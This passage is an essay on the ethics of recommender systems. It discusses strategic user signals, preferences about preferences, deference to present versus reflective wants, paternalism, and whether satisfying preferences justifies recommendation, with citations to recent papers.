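In *Recommending to Strategic Users*, Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) also found strategic choices in an online survey, and modelled them as signals that new users send while the system is learning their preferences. According to Cen and colleagues, this model predicts that people, especially minorities, exaggerate how much they differ from others. For example, a listener who likes both pop and Armenian folk music might avoid pop at first, because playing one pop song could lead the system to group her with the majority.

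A strategic click, made to influence future recommendations, is more like an instruction than a reflex, so it may deserve more deference than an ordinary click. However, the platform records both the same way. Controls that let people enjoy a song and separately ask for fewer like it would remove much of the reason to misrepresent their tastes.

### Whose judgement counts

If recommendations can change what a person wants, the instruction to defer to the user is ambiguous. The platform could defer to what she wanted before the change, to what she wants now, or to what she would want after careful reflection.

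If a platform deferred only to what users want now, it would be rewarded for any change it made to those wants. Ashton and Franklin note that it becomes impossible to know whether a system is doing a very good job or has changed its users so that it appears to. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, they propose that recommenders take account of people's preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy celebrity gossip but wish she didn't, or be bored by opera but wish she loved it. A platform could ask people which interests they would like to develop and which they would like to lose. If it used Carroll and colleagues' method, it could then exempt the changes they asked for from the penalty.

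It could ask again after the change, which gives four possible outcomes:

| Wanted the change beforehand | Glad of it afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A listener asks for opera and comes to love it |
| Yes | No | A reader asks for daily war news and becomes anxious |
| No | No | A viewer regrets a new gossip habit |
| No | Yes | A reader adopts a political view he used to reject |

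The platform should continue with the opera, let the anxious reader withdraw her request, and help the viewer break her habit. The reader with the new political view is the hard case. He may have read good reporting and changed his mind for good reasons, or he may have fallen for a conspiracy theory. He would give the same two answers either way, so the platform would have to look at how the change came about.

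Preferences about preferences can shift as well. After a year of watching videos about ambition, a person may want to want success more than she did. Asking people about these preferences when they join would at least record answers that the platform itself had not yet influenced.

Another option is to defer to what the user would want after reflection, as in Vendrov and Nixon's definition of an aligned recommender. Nobody can observe this, so the platform has to guess, and it may mistake its own opinions for the user's better judgement. People also reflect using what they have read, and a user whose news comes from a feed full of hoaxes will reason from those hoaxes. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2025) argues that recommendation algorithms can influence who people are as well as what they do. If so, even careful reflection does not free a user's judgement from the feed's influence.

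### The charge of paternalism

Whenever a platform departs from what users currently choose, it can be accused of treating adults like children. A nurse who watches silly videos after a night shift may say in a survey that she ought to read more. If the platform removes the videos because of that answer, it enforces an ideal she may never have meant to live by.

The objection is strong when a platform alone decides which wants are unworthy. It is weaker when the person set the restriction herself, as with the month-long pauses Trattner proposes, because the platform then enforces her decision.

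The objection also has less force against removing an incentive. Krueger and colleagues distinguish a system with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. They think the first is often better, because people should be free to change their minds when they meet good arguments or evidence. A company that stops rewarding its recommender for making people predictable does not override any choice its users make. Carroll and colleagues' penalty needs a better justification, because it can lower the rank of something a person now sincerely wants.

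### Is satisfying preferences a justification at all?

Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, question the assumption behind most of this debate. Researchers usually describe recommenders as estimating people's preferences and using them to recommend good items. Khosrowi and Beck point out that this description is a moral justification, which assumes that a recommender is good because it makes people better off, and that people are better off when they get what they prefer. They argue that the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and relies instead on old economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since contradicted.

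The justification for deferring to users' choices rests on two assumptions, and either can fail. The first is that choices reveal preferences, but a man may watch until one in the morning because autoplay is on. The second is that satisfying a preference benefits the person, which is false when someone wants a fake cure because she believes it works.

Recommendations can also change the preferences they are meant to satisfy. *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) discusses predictions that steer the world towards certain outcomes. If a recommender predicts that a reader will like ragebait and shows her so much of it that she comes to like it, it has satisfied a preference that it produced. The ragebait post in the earlier example is worth 0.9 by her present preferences and 0.2 by her initial ones. The instruction to satisfy her preferences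 does not specify which value to use.

Designers could reply that they don't need a complete theory of welfare because, as the Netflix engineer argued, people would surely rather have Netflix's suggestions than random ones. That argument may justify having a recommender, but it gives no reason to rank by clicks instead of survey answers, or by users' initial preferences instead of their present ones.

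A more ambitious reply is to build an explicit standard of welfare into the system. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) does this for suggestions about where to go in a simulated city with 250 inhabitants. One version of its recommender filters suggestions by how likely they are to benefit the person, and another by the regret they might cause. Designers who use such filters have to state what they count as a benefit, so others can criticise it. But the researchers specified each simulated inhabitant's true preferences, and Khosrowi and Beck doubt that recommenders have genuine information of this kind about real people.

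People's right to decide, rather than their welfare, could also justify deferring to them. On this view, a recommender is legitimate if its users chose it, understand roughly what it does and can easily replace it, even if they sometimes choose badly. This argument does not require proof that satisfying people's preferences makes them better off, and it fits Bluesky's custom feeds better than a default feed that many people do not know how to change. It still depends on independent judgement, because a feed that can change what people want may also change whether they want to leave it.
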